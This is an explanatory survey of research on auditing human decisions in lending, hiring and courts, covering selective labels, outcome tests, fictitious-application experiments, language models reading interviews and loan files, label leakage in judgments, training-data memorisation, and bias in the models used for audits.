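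Job and loan files contain private and commercial information, and a company that shares them may be supplying evidence against itself. Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025), in *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, note that data on job interviews are rarely available and usually come from a single firm. Even a cooperative company may supply an incomplete record. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, obtained loan officers' written comments from a Chinese small-business lender, but only for loans the officers had approved.

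### Results exist only for accepted applicants

A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and an employer never finds out how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because "label" is the machine-learning term for the outcome a model learns to predict. A loan officer's record therefore includes defaults on approved loans but not refusals of people who would have repaid, so a very strict officer can have a flawless record while turning away many good applicants.

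An auditor could train a predictor on accepted applicants to estimate how rejected ones would have done. This works only if rejected applicants resemble accepted ones with the same recorded facts. Often they don't, because the officer or recruiter knew something the record leaves out, such as how the applicant came across in conversation. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, for some measures of error, the data in that case support only a range of answers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the record is complete. For example, a bank that has always refused people with no credit history has no data on how such borrowers repay.

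Prejudice in hiring can make a model trained on the hiring records favour the group that was discriminated against. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers a hiring manager who is biased against African American applicants. Suppose the manager hires white applicants with a certain CV after a decent interview, but African American applicants with the same CV only after an outstanding one. The African American recruits then do better at work. The data include the CV but not the interview, so a model trained on them predicts that any African American applicant with that CV will do well. The more biased the manager, the more the model favours the group. An auditor using this model would be right to suspect that the manager had turned away good African American applicants, but some of the applicants it flagged would really have interviewed poorly.

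Disagreement between decision-makers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. If a lenient loan officer accepts the kind of applicant a strict colleague refuses, the lenient officer's borrowers show how the applicants the colleague refused might have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) identifies the assumptions needed to calculate a predictor's error rate exactly this way, and concludes that they are overly strong. The method provides no information about applicants whom every officer refuses.

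### The outcome test and its flaw

The outcome test, a popular test for discrimination introduced by the economist Gary Becker in 1957, looks only at accepted applicants and compares how well those from each group turn out. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, this suggests that the lender accepts minority applicants only when they are exceptionally well qualified, as Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*.

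The test can give the wrong answer when groups contain different mixes of risk. Suppose a lender can accurately estimate each applicant's risk of default and treats three groups as follows.

| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' risk of default | Half 2%, half 9% | All 9% | Half 5.5%, half 9% |
| Highest risk the lender accepts | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Share accepted | 100% | 100% | 50% |
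| Default rate among borrowers | 5.5% | 9% | 5.5% |

Groups X and Y face the same rule, but X's borrowers default less often, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the lender is stricter with X. Groups X and Z have the same default rate, so the test shows no difference, even though the lender refuses people in Z with a 9% risk that it would accept in X.

Economists call this flaw infra-marginality. An average includes people far from the cutoff, such as the applicants in X with a 2% risk, who reveal nothing about where it is. The riskiest people the lender accepts are more informative. Their risk is 9% in X and Y but only 5.5% in Z. The same problem arises in hiring. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a paper about LinkedIn, gives the example of an employer who applies one standard to everyone and still ends up with recruits whose average performance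 differs by group.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a partial solution that needs little extra data. Its test indicates discrimination against a group only if the lender accepts a smaller share of that group's applicants and those it accepts repay more often. In the table, comparing X with Y no longer raises a false alarm, because the lender accepts everyone in both groups. Comparing Z with Y correctly detects the stricter rule for Z, but comparing Z with X still misses it, because their default rates are equal. An auditor can therefore take a positive result seriously, but a negative one does not rule out discrimination.

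Gaebler and Goel prove that a positive result is correct under one main assumption: as the estimated chance of repayment rises, the proportion of applicants who belong to a given group must either keep rising or keep falling. This assumption can fail when risk is easier to judge in one group than in the other. In their example, a lender accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay, so the combined test wrongly indicates discrimination.

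The assumption held approximately when tested on data from lending, law schools, bail and policing. But the lending data included repayment outcomes only for people who had received loans, so the problem of selective labels affects that test as well.

### Random assignment and the borderline applicant

An auditor can compare applicants near the cutoff by using differences in how strict loan officers are, as long as applicants are assigned to officers almost at random. Suppose a strict officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants and a lenient one approves 70. If the two groups of applicants are alike, and the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the extra ten are borderline applicants. If the strict officer's loans earn £12,000 per 100 applicants and the lenient officer's earn £13,000, the extra ten loans earn an average of £100 each.

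The auditor then repeats the calculation for another group. If borderline immigrants bring in £600 each and borderline native-born applicants £100, the lender is turning away immigrants who would be more profitable than some of the native-born applicants it accepts.

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to a high-cost lender in the UK, using statistical models and no language model. The lender assigned first-time applicants by blind rotation to loan examiners of the same nationality within each branch. Examiners decided quickly after limited contact with the applicant. The only decision to audit was whether they accepted or refused the application, because they had no say over the amount, interest rate or repayment schedule.

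Borderline immigrant applicants earned the lender £570 more in long-run profit than borderline native-born applicants, or nearly four times as much. Borderline older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones, or more than twice as much. Profits from borderline women and men did not differ significantly. An ordinary comparison of borrowers suggested much smaller gaps, so the flaw in the outcome test can cause large errors in practice.

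Dobbie and colleagues favour an explanation based on the examiners' incentives rather than prejudice. The lender judged its examiners on whether borrowers defaulted in the short run. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default in that period than other borrowers who were equally profitable in the long run. When the researchers repeated the test with short-run default as the outcome, the bias disappeared. The examiners appear to have done what the company rewarded, harming its profits and some applicants. Replacing them would probably change little if the incentives stayed the same.

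This result also shows that an outcome test can only find bias relative to a chosen outcome. An audit of the same lender using the company's own performance measure would have cleared it. Long-run profit better measures what the lender lost, but at a high-cost lender it doesn't measure what was good for the borrower.

The method also depends on the lenient officer approving everyone the strict one would. Pattern noise can break this assumption even when applicants are assigned to officers at random. If officers disagree about which applicants are better, the difference between their approvals no longer isolates the borderline cases.

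### Fictitious applications

Researchers can avoid selective labels by inventing the applicants. In a paired test, they send an employer two applications that differ in one detail, such as a name, and compare the replies. This real-world counterfactual test doesn't require the employer's files or any information about how recruits perform.

The largest recent example is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). The researchers sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They applied to up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. The researchers varied other details, including age and sex, at random so that these would balance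 out over thousands of applications.

Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. Applicants with Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with white names, a relative gap of about 9%.

Racial gaps varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the biggest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a threshold at which they would expect about one of the 23 to be a false alarm. The average gender gap was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that measured only the average gaps across the labour market would have missed these differences between companies.

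Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains the differences between companies, because the gaps varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website. The gaps were much smaller at companies whose replies came from a few central phone numbers. Central hiring offices may apply a more uniform standard, although companies that centralise their hiring may also differ in other ways.

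The experiment is limited as an inconsistency audit because the researchers spread the applications over many places, partly to average out the quirks of individual hiring managers. They estimate that at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 flagged companies discriminated against Black names, but this leaves open how much a candidate's chances depended on which manager read the application.

A Chilean experiment comes closer to answering that question for loans. Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned loan requests to men and women, who submitted them to a representative sample of bank loan officers. Requests from women were 18.3% less likely to succeed. Because the researchers knew which officer had handled each request, they could trace most of the difference to a subset of biased officers, particularly male ones. They also told a random selection of officers that women in Chile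 repay more reliably than men. Among biased officers, those who received this information discriminated more than those who didn't, so showing people the relevant statistics may not correct their bias.

Paired applications cover only the first stage of hiring, because an invented person can't attend an interview or start work. Unequal treatment has the same result for the applicant whether the decision-maker was prejudiced or was using group membership as a clue to risk. According to Dobbie and colleagues, such tests reveal unequal treatment but don't show which of these reasons explains it.

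### Language models that read interviews

Very few studies from 2025 or 2026 use a language model to check human decisions by reading interviews, recruiters' notes, performance reviews or loan files. The nearest example in hiring, part of the study by Amer and colleagues, concerns practice interviews.

On a website where software engineers interview each other by video, women's code received ratings 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's across about 60,000 mock interviews. The gap remained when researchers compared code that had done equally well in automated tests. They then had computer science students rate a sample of code from the site without video. The students gave men and women equal scores, whether they saw the programmer's first name or only initials. The gap therefore seems to arise when two people talk to each other, so a test with fictitious CVs could not detect it.

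The researchers used a language model to study what happens in those conversations. The website hadn't kept its recordings, so they analysed all 189 mock interviews that a similar service had published on YouTube. The interviewers were professionals with experience of hiring for large technology companies. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the behaviour of both people in each video thirty times. The recordings included voices but not faces, and the prompts didn't mention gender.

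The model rated interviewers 0.41 standard deviations harsher and 0.37 standard deviations more condescending when the candidate was a woman. It also detected more interruptions by interviewers in those interviews. Interviewers rated as harsh or condescending tended to give candidates lower marks for their code.

These findings justify further study but are weak evidence on their own. Only about 7% of the videos, roughly 13 interviews, featured a woman. Rating each video thirty times makes the scores steadier but doesn't add any women to the sample. The model could hear the candidates' voices, so its own associations with women's voices may have influenced its ratings. A candidate's poor performance may also explain both the interviewer's impatience and the low mark. Having people rate the same interviews from transcripts with all signs of gender removed would help separate these explanations.

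Other recent work on recruitment comes close to an audit without being one:

- Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer or an AI one, and human recruiters then made the hiring decisions. Applicants whom the AI had interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to an abstract of the study in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), the AI drew out more relevant information, and recruiters gave more weight to standardised tests after an AI interview. So the way a company collects information affects what its recruiters decide, but the experiment doesn't show whether two recruiters would agree about the same candidate.
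- *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) had eight recruiters choose between the same pairs of candidates, which is the design of a classic noise audit. Recruiters who agreed more often with a language model also agreed more often with the majority. The aim was to validate the model, though, and each recruiter's own vote counted towards the majority.
- Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026), in *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, examined letters for applicants to a US neurology training programme. They used word-counting software, and they studied the people who wrote the letters, not those who chose between the applicants.

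### Language models that read loan files

Loan officers' notes are promising material for an audit because they record impressions and background details that don't fit into a form. Lenders call this soft information. *Can soft information survive organizational distance?* reports that the text officers at a large European bank sent to headquarters affected both the outcome and the speed of decisions.

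Notes can also help an auditor look for occasion noise. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, 2018) used employees' notes on their contact with clients to study lending at a large US credit union. Loans that relied on soft information turned out worse if they were made when officers were busy, before weekends or around national holidays. The study predates modern language models.

Chen and colleagues looked for similar effects in 18,490 loans that the Chinese lender's officers approved in 2024. An AI system recommended a decision and terms, and an officer then spoke to the applicant and made the final decision. The researchers turned the officers' comments into simple indicators, such as whether a comment was long or mentioned support from the borrower's family. They compared each loan's actual profit with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned.

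Officers beat the AI's estimated profit on 52% of loans but did slightly worse on average, because a few of their loans went very badly. They did better when their comments contained more soft information, and worse when the borrower came from their own province. Loans they approved at busy times or just before dinner also did a little worse, but this effect was no longer significant once the analysis included the other factors, so the study gives only weak support to the idea that tired officers lend badly. Like the Shanghai prosecutors, the officers had seen the software's recommendation before deciding.

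Researchers who do give loan officers' writing to a language model may have a purpose other than checking the officers. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, had ChatGPT interpret and rewrite officers' assessments to predict which borrowers would default.

Voboril's prototype at Erste Bank comes closest to a language-model audit of loan files. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in two steps. The model first extracts every rule in the bank's lending policy about what a loan application must contain. It then checks an application against each rule and gives a verdict with reasons. Bank staff can inspect and correct the rules before checking starts.

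The first step was very stable. The model extracted 34 to 36 rules in each of five runs. Of the 37 different rules it found, 33 appeared in every run, including all 16 that an expert considered critical.

Voboril then tested 36 rules on 11 real corporate loan applications, making 396 checks. The files contained 13 known policy exceptions, which are permitted departures from the rules and must be declared by staff. The model flagged 11 of them. It identified another but recorded the rule as satisfied because the file already declared the exception. It missed the last one because it couldn't determine whether some conditions in the file belonged to the new loan or an old one. It also found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral and an uncompleted environmental risk form.

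The model did not return a verdict of compliance in 106 of the 396 checks, or nearly ten per application, though several of these flags could concern the same problem. An expert examined only a selection of them, so the share of false alarms is unknown, but Voboril reports that the model tends to flag too much. In one case, the model correctly reported that the documents it had lacked an analysis of industry risk. The analysis was missing only because the researcher hadn't given the model the full set of documents, so the flag isn't evidence about the quality of the bank's work. All 11 applications had known exceptions, so the test doesn't show how many flags the model would raise on an application without any.

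The prototype checks whether a file follows written rules, not whether two officers would treat the same company alike. Two applications can both comply fully and still get different answers, because the policy leaves room for judgement. But a bank could use the same checks to audit consistency if it ran them on thousands of files and recorded who had prepared and approved each one. It could then compare how often different officers leave exceptions undeclared, or how often they approve loans with the same kind of exception. For a fair comparison, the bank would have to include refused applications and check that the model didn't raise false alarms more often on some officers' files than on others, for instance because those officers write longer or less orderly reports.

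## Label leakage: when the record gives away the decision

An auditor can usually separate what a loan applicant or exam candidate submitted from what someone decided about it. This is harder with court records, because the document courts usually publish is the judgment, which a judge writes after deciding the case. Any part of a judgment can reveal the result, so an audit model that reads it may predict decisions very accurately by picking up these clues and still be useless for finding inconsistent decisions.

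### How a leak hides an odd decision

When the text leaks the actual decision, a model's prediction moves towards that decision, even if it is unusual. This shrinks the gap between prediction and decision that an audit should flag. Suppose burglaries with the same facts normally get 12 months, and three judges gave 12, 15 and 36 months. A model that sees only the facts predicts 12 months each time. If the text also hints at the sentence, the prediction moves part of the way from 12 months to the actual sentence. The table shows the remaining gap in months.

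| Actual sentence | No leak | Every record leaks 90% | Records leak unevenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 24 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

With a threshold of six months, the model without a leak flags the 36-month sentence. The model with a 90% leak flags nothing, yet it looks more accurate because its average error is 0.9 months instead of 9.

Lowering the threshold solves the problem only if every record leaks equally. In the last column, the judge who gave 36 months explained the sentence at length, and the explanation leaked 95% of the difference. The short judgment in the other case leaked half, so the ordinary 15-month sentence now has the larger gap. This pattern is plausible in real courts because a judge who goes outside the usual range has more to explain.

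A language model acting as a second judge loses its independence in the same way. Even a model that only extracts facts can be affected: if it has read that the burglar got 36 months, it may be more likely to record that he showed no remorse. Extracting the facts from a copy of the record with the ruling removed, and the outcome in a separate pass, reduces this risk.

### When the text states the answer

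The most obvious leak is a sentence that states the decision. For example, the last pages of a California parole transcript give the result. Hong's small models read only selected passages, but an auditor who gave a current model the whole transcript would also give it the decision.

In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how often a program could find the answer without any model. The benchmark uses court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Most of its tasks ask for facts such as the type of court or document. These facts matter less to an auditor than who won, but they can leak in the same way. The program searched the first 1,500 characters of each text for the names of the possible answers. It identified the form of Dutch documents 96% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common form. On French court types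 it scored 84%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Some of the leakage came from how Ovcharov had collected the documents. All 1,000 Lithuanian decisions had a court portal header that gave the type and subject of the case. After Ovcharov removed the header, only 58 documents still leaked the label, and the program's score on Lithuanian court types fell from 75% to 49%.

Ovcharov then masked the names of the answers in six tasks and tested nine language models on the same documents with and without the masks. Eight of the nine lost accuracy significantly in most tasks. One model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52% on the Dutch documents, which is close to guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 was almost unaffected, which could mean that it understood the documents or that it found clues the masks didn't cover.

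The benchmark's French outcome task is the closest to an audit. The models saw only the facts section, with the ruling removed, and predicted how the case ended. Seven of the models scored between 30% and 41%, while always guessing the most common outcome would score 32%. Most of these cases came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews points of law, so the facts alone may be of little use for predicting the result. Still, a model that scores this close to guessing gives an auditor no useful standard for judging individual decisions.

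### Facts chosen to fit the decision

Even with the ruling removed, a judgment still contains the judge's account of the facts, which the judge selected and worded with the result in mind. That account may suggest who lost by saying that the tribunal did "not accept" some evidence, or that a party "failed to establish" an allegation.

Label leakage is a long-standing criticism of research that claims to predict court decisions. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 such papers. According to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), many of them "predicted" the verdict from the text of the final judgment, which included the verdict. A lawyer deciding whether to bring a case cannot use such a system, because the judgment does not exist yet.

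The criticism also applies to audits, even though an auditor works on past cases and doesn't need to forecast anything. The auditor needs a prediction that is independent of the decision, and a prediction based on text written to justify that decision is not independent. A leaking model gives a lawyer who relies on it an inflated estimate of its accuracy, and it causes an auditor to flag too few decisions.

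*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured label leakage in UK employment tribunal cases. The dataset contained 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, covering matters such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. A language model had summarised the facts of each case, prompted to leave out the outcome. People with legal training checked the summaries for 1,128 claims, and for about a quarter of these, at least one of two readers found language that gave the result away.

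The main test used a simple statistical model that took 5,000 three-word phrases as input. The language model DeepSeek picked out 200 of these phrases, such as "respondents failed to", as likely leaks. A model trained on those 200 phrases alone predicted outcomes better than PhD students specialising in employment law who had read the same summaries.

Watson and colleagues also removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model from scratch, and its score barely fell. They conclude that such models use leaked information when it is present but can still learn something useful without it.

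That conclusion depends on whether the 200 phrases were the right ones. A law professor and a PhD candidate each checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, which is little better than chance. The list may therefore have missed many leaks, and the retrained model could have used those instead. The list also included phrases that may be legitimate evidence, such as "sought to amend", which describes a step a party can take before the tribunal decides anything. The experiment shows that a few stock phrases reveal a lot about the outcome, but it is weaker evidence that deleting them removes the leakage.

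When language models help write judgments, the text may fit the outcome even more closely. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where judges make an initial decision, a language model writes reasoning to support it, and the judges revise the draft. If the drafting model writes equally fluent reasons for any decision, an audit model reading these judgments is less likely to spot weakly supported decisions.

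### The Chinese sentencing study

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making*, aimed to detect unusual criminal sentences automatically. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who tested grading models.) They analysed 460,486 Chinese criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges. They trained four types of neural network that predate today's large language models (LSTM, BiLSTM, TextCNN and a Transformer) to predict the length of a sentence from text in the judgment.

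The researchers compared each prediction with the actual sentence and combined the gaps into a "heterogeneity index" for each charge:

index = median size of the gap / median sentence

If the median sentence for a charge is 12 months and the median gap is 3 months, the index is 0.25. The index was highest for producing or distributing obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders, and misappropriation of funds. Zhou and colleagues concluded that judges were most likely to give deviant sentences for these crimes.

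What the index measures depends on which text went into the predictors. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) explains that a Chinese judgment has four main parts: the facts, the court's view, the relevant laws and the judgment itself, which contains the sentence. Zhou and colleagues used the passages headed "as determined through trial" and "considered by the court", which correspond to the first two. This avoids the most obvious leak by leaving out the section that formally announces the sentence.

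The first passage can still leak the decision, because it contains the facts as the court found them. Those findings reflect the judge's view of whom to believe, as credibility findings do in asylum files.

The second passage, the court's view, reveals more about the decision. *Interpretable Charge Predictions for Criminal Cases* (2018), which used judgments with the same layout, treats the text between "our court hold that" and the charge as the court's reasons for that charge. The court's view can also discuss whether the defendant surrendered or confessed, say that the defendant deserves lighter punishment, or accept the sentence the prosecutor recommended. A predictor can learn that certain phrases usually come before short prison terms. If a judge is lenient for no good reason and writes that leniency is appropriate, the model will predict a lenient sentence and the case will look normal.

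But an auditor can't simply discard the court's view, because that may be where the judgment discusses a confession, which is a proper reason for a shorter sentence. The auditor needs the fact of the confession without the judge's conclusion about how much it should count. The summary published with Zhou and colleagues' study describes no step for separating the two, and no comparison with a predictor trained on the findings of fact alone.

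If a sentence looks odd given the findings but normal once the predictor is also given the court's view, something in the judge's reasoning accounts for the difference. It may be a confession, or only the judge's statement that leniency is appropriate. A person reading those cases could tell which.

Leakage also makes the ranking of charges unreliable. Suppose two charges both have a median sentence of 12 months. Without leakage, their median gaps would be 4 months and 2 months, giving indexes of 0.33 and 0.17. If leakage closes 90% of the gap for the first charge and none of it for the second, the first index falls to 0.03, and the charge with the less consistent sentences looks much more consistent. An index can also be too high if a charge has few cases to learn from, because poor predictions would raise it even if judges agreed with one another.

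Using medians also makes individual cases harder to find. If judges sentence 90% of defendants for some crime almost identically and the other 10% very inconsistently, the median gap stays small and the charge ranks low.

Zhou and colleagues examined misappropriation of funds more closely. As expected, larger sums went with longer sentences and confessions with shorter ones, but the way sentences varied with the defendant's use of the money seemed to contradict official interpretations of the law. According to the Chinese abstract of *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making*, legal experts then analysed two representative flagged cases to check whether the method had identified them correctly. Two cases are a very small sample, and checking flagged cases can't reveal odd decisions that went unflagged because of leakage.

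Chinese courts already use software that alerts a judge's superiors to unusual draft judgments, so the direction of the error matters in practice. A system with label leakage would flag fewer judgments, partly because it would treat the judges' reasons as facts of the case. It would also flag judges less often if they wrote their conclusions into their findings.

### Names, lengths and templates

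A record can give away the decision through details unrelated to the case, and the decision-maker's name is often the most useful of these to a predictor. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The limits of sentencing discretion"), studied nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The judge's identity explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges sentenced much as their colleagues did, but a small number departed significantly from the collective practice.

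Wu used the judge's identity to find those outliers. A predictor given the judge's name learns to predict long sentences from a harsh judge, so the audit can fail to flag them. This effect is strongest for the few judges whose decisions most need a second look.

Deleting the name may not be enough, since a judge's stock phrases or the layout of a court's documents can identify the author. Ovcharov had to mask a code inside the Dutch case numbers because it identified the body that issued the document. The length of a note can also reveal the decision. In Harris County, a magistrate who sets a secured bond has to give reasons, so if longer notes usually mean a secured bond, a model could learn to predict the decision from the note's length.

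Documents from before the decision can also contain clues from the decision-maker. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments, then tested it on a later term. The model correctly predicted 74% of the justices' votes and 82% of case outcomes, while forecasters on a prediction site correctly predicted 80% of votes and 76% of outcomes.

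Stiglitz's model makes real forecasts, unlike most of the work that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, but it does so partly by learning each justice's leanings and what their questions signal. Adding the oral arguments improved predictions a great deal for Justices Jackson and Sotomayor and hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. Learning these signals is useful for forecasting, but in an audit, a model that predicts a vote from a justice's hostile questions has learned about the justice as well as the case. A parole commissioner's questions could reveal the decision in the same way, even in a transcript that stops before it.

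### Cases the model has already read

The decision can leak even when the input doesn't reveal it, because a large language model may have seen the decision in training. Court judgments, news reports about them and later appeals are on the internet. A model that recognises a famous case may recall the sentence the court imposed rather than infer it from the facts.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o had memorised two kinds of economic data. They took descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, gave the model the first half of each description and asked it to complete the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word, as well as 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019.

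Telling the model to ignore later information made little difference. GPT-4o still completed 330 descriptions exactly when the prompt told it not to use information from after the bill's introduction. With a similar instruction, the number of headlines completed exactly rose from 60 to 73. An auditor therefore can't fix the problem by telling a model to ignore how a case ended.

GPT-4o also predicted whether the bills would pass, and was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Always predicting failure would have scored higher, at 92.6% and 94.0%, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate. The accuracy therefore doesn't support Ludwig and colleagues' claim that it came from training on the bills. The exact completions are better evidence of that training, but they show only that the model remembered the bills' descriptions, not their results.

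The completion test can give both false negatives and false positives. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a model can benefit from having seen a text without being able to recite it, so a model that fails to complete a judgment may still have read it. Legal documents are also full of standard wording that a model could complete correctly without having seen the case. An auditor should therefore test distinctive passages and ask the model for the outcome from the case name alone, so that it has no facts to reason from.

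### What the econometric condition does and doesn't cover

Ludwig and colleagues set out when a researcher can trust a language model's measured accuracy. The condition, which they call "no training leakage", concerns how the researcher's choice of documents relates to the model's training data. For each document, the source of bias is

P(in training data | in the researcher's sample) / P(in training data) − 1

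The first probability is the chance that the model trained on the document, given that the researcher chose it. The second is the same chance without knowing what the researcher chose. If the two are equal, the term is zero. If the researcher's sample favours documents the model has seen, and the model does better on those, its measured accuracy will be too high. The condition holds when the term is zero for every document, or at least unrelated to how well the model performs.

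They describe several ways to meet this condition. A researcher can use a model with published, fixed weights and test it only on documents that appeared after its release. A researcher can also use confidential records that have never been public, such as case notes used to predict pretrial release, or draw a random sample from a known collection. The random draw is unrelated to what the model trained on, so accuracy on the sample is a fair estimate of accuracy on the whole collection. Finally, a researcher who studies every document in a collection and draws no conclusions beyond it satisfies the condition automatically.

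Only the first two are enough for an audit. Suppose a model has memorised every judgment a court has published. Its accuracy on a random sample of those judgments correctly estimates its accuracy on all of them, so the condition holds. But the model would reproduce each odd sentencing decision from memory and flag none of them. An auditor needs the stricter guarantee that the model has not seen the decision in the case under review.

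Using only cases decided after a model's training cutoff ensures that the model hasn't seen the results, but it limits what can be audited. A model released this year can't audit the past decade's decisions this way, and a court may take years to produce enough new ones to compare its judges. The companies behind closed models don't disclose their training data. Ludwig and colleagues cite work that casts doubt on the cutoff dates these companies publish, and warnings that documents sent to a closed model may end up in a later model's training data. Confidential files suit audits best, since parole boards, banks and exam boards hold many that were never public. The auditor still has to check that no newspaper or appeal court has published the result.

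### Cleaning the record

The most reliable way to prevent leaks in the text is to use documents that were finished before the decision. Exam scripts, loan applications, claim forms and written arguments in court all qualify. Watson and colleagues note that researchers can seldom get these court documents in large numbers, particularly in the UK.

Switching to earlier documents can remove evidence as well as the leak. In a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights, described by Watson and colleagues, Medvedeva and others found that predictions got worse when models used documents from before the judgment. Part of the drop may come from removing the leak, and part from losing evidence that came out later. An auditor with incomplete files would wrongly flag more decisions, as with the Harris County bail data.

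Where only the judgment is available, the auditor can mask the revealing parts. This is easy for names and formal rulings but much harder for the wording of the facts. Broad masking rules also remove information that the audit needs. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) found that case descriptions in two legal datasets sometimes named the very statutes a model was supposed to predict. The researchers masked every number, which also hid dates and sums of money. They accepted this because such figures seldom matter when choosing a statute, but the sum is one of the most important facts in an audit of sentences for misappropriating funds.

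If an auditor masks phrases only after training, the predictor may perform badly because it had relied heavily on them. Retraining it on the masked text, as Watson and colleagues did, makes it learn from whatever remains.

### Testing for what remains

Ovcharov recommends reporting three scores for every task: one from always guessing the most common answer, one from a simple keyword search, and one from each of several models with the answers masked. The first two take almost no work. But a keyword search misses indirect clues, so a low score doesn't show that a record is free of leakage. Splitting the test cases by whether human readers think they leak the decision, as Watson and colleagues also did, can catch some of the leaks the search misses.

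A counterfactual test can check for leaks more directly. A lawyer could rewrite the reasoning in some judgments to support a much longer sentence, without changing the underlying facts. If the predicted sentence gets longer, the model is relying on the judge's reasoning. The rewriting takes skilled work, but a few dozen cases might be enough to reveal a large leak.

Very high accuracy can also be a sign of leakage. Suppose that on every asylum claim, seven out of eight judges would give the same answer. Two judges chosen at random would then agree about 78% of the time (0.875² + 0.125²), close to Auerbach and Sobel's preferred estimate for US immigration courts. If claims are assigned to judges at random, a model with no information about the judge or the result can do no better than predict the majority's answer, which is right 87.5% of the time. If some claims were easier than others but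 average agreement stayed at 78%, the maximum accuracy would be lower. A model that scored 95% on such claims would have to be getting information about the judge or the result.

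## Bias and instability in the audit model

An audit model can be biased or inconsistent even if it was never shown the decision under review. How this distorts the audit depends on the model's task.

A model that only extracts facts distorts the audit if it misreads one group's files more often than another's. Suppose a model reads parole transcripts and labels 40% of candidates in group A as remorseful, compared with 30% in group B, but many people in group B speak through an interpreter and the model misses some of their remorse. An auditor who compares candidates with the same extracted facts will then match some remorseful people in group B with unremorseful people in group A. If the board treats both groups alike, it will appear to favour group B. If it is biased against group B, the misreadings will hide some of that bias.

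A predictor trained on an institution's records learns the institution's past bias as the norm, such as the rule in the earlier example against prisoners who need interpreters. A general-purpose language model may have learned similar biases from its training text, even if it was never trained on the institution's records.

When the model acts as a second judge, its own leanings enter the result directly:

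measured gap = decision-makers' gap − model's gap

If recruiters treat two groups alike and the model favours group A by 3 percentage points, the recruiters will look biased against group A by 3 points. If the recruiters also favour group A by 3 points, the audit will not detect their bias.

### Sentences that change with irrelevant details

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) ran counterfactual tests on 16 language models, using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Legal experts listed 65 characteristics that shouldn't affect a sentence, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time and asked the models for a sentence. They left out cases where the characteristic could matter in law, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

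With the randomness setting at zero, changing a characteristic changed the sentence in more than 15% of documents on average. Some of those changes were probably random, because a model can answer the same question differently even at that setting. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested whether each characteristic moved sentences consistently in one direction. They ran 96 tests per model, of which about ten would look significant by chance at a 10% threshold. For 14 of 15 models, more tests were significant than chance could explain. The comparison with chance treats the tests as independent, which probably overstates its certainty, but this is unlikely to account for the result in nearly every model.

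The biases tended to match those that earlier research had found in people. Where sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences. Defendants registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones where household registration mattered. A model that shares the courts' bias won't flag it in an audit. Models that came closer to the real sentences were also more biased, so choosing an audit model for its accuracy at reproducing past decisions could make the problem worse.

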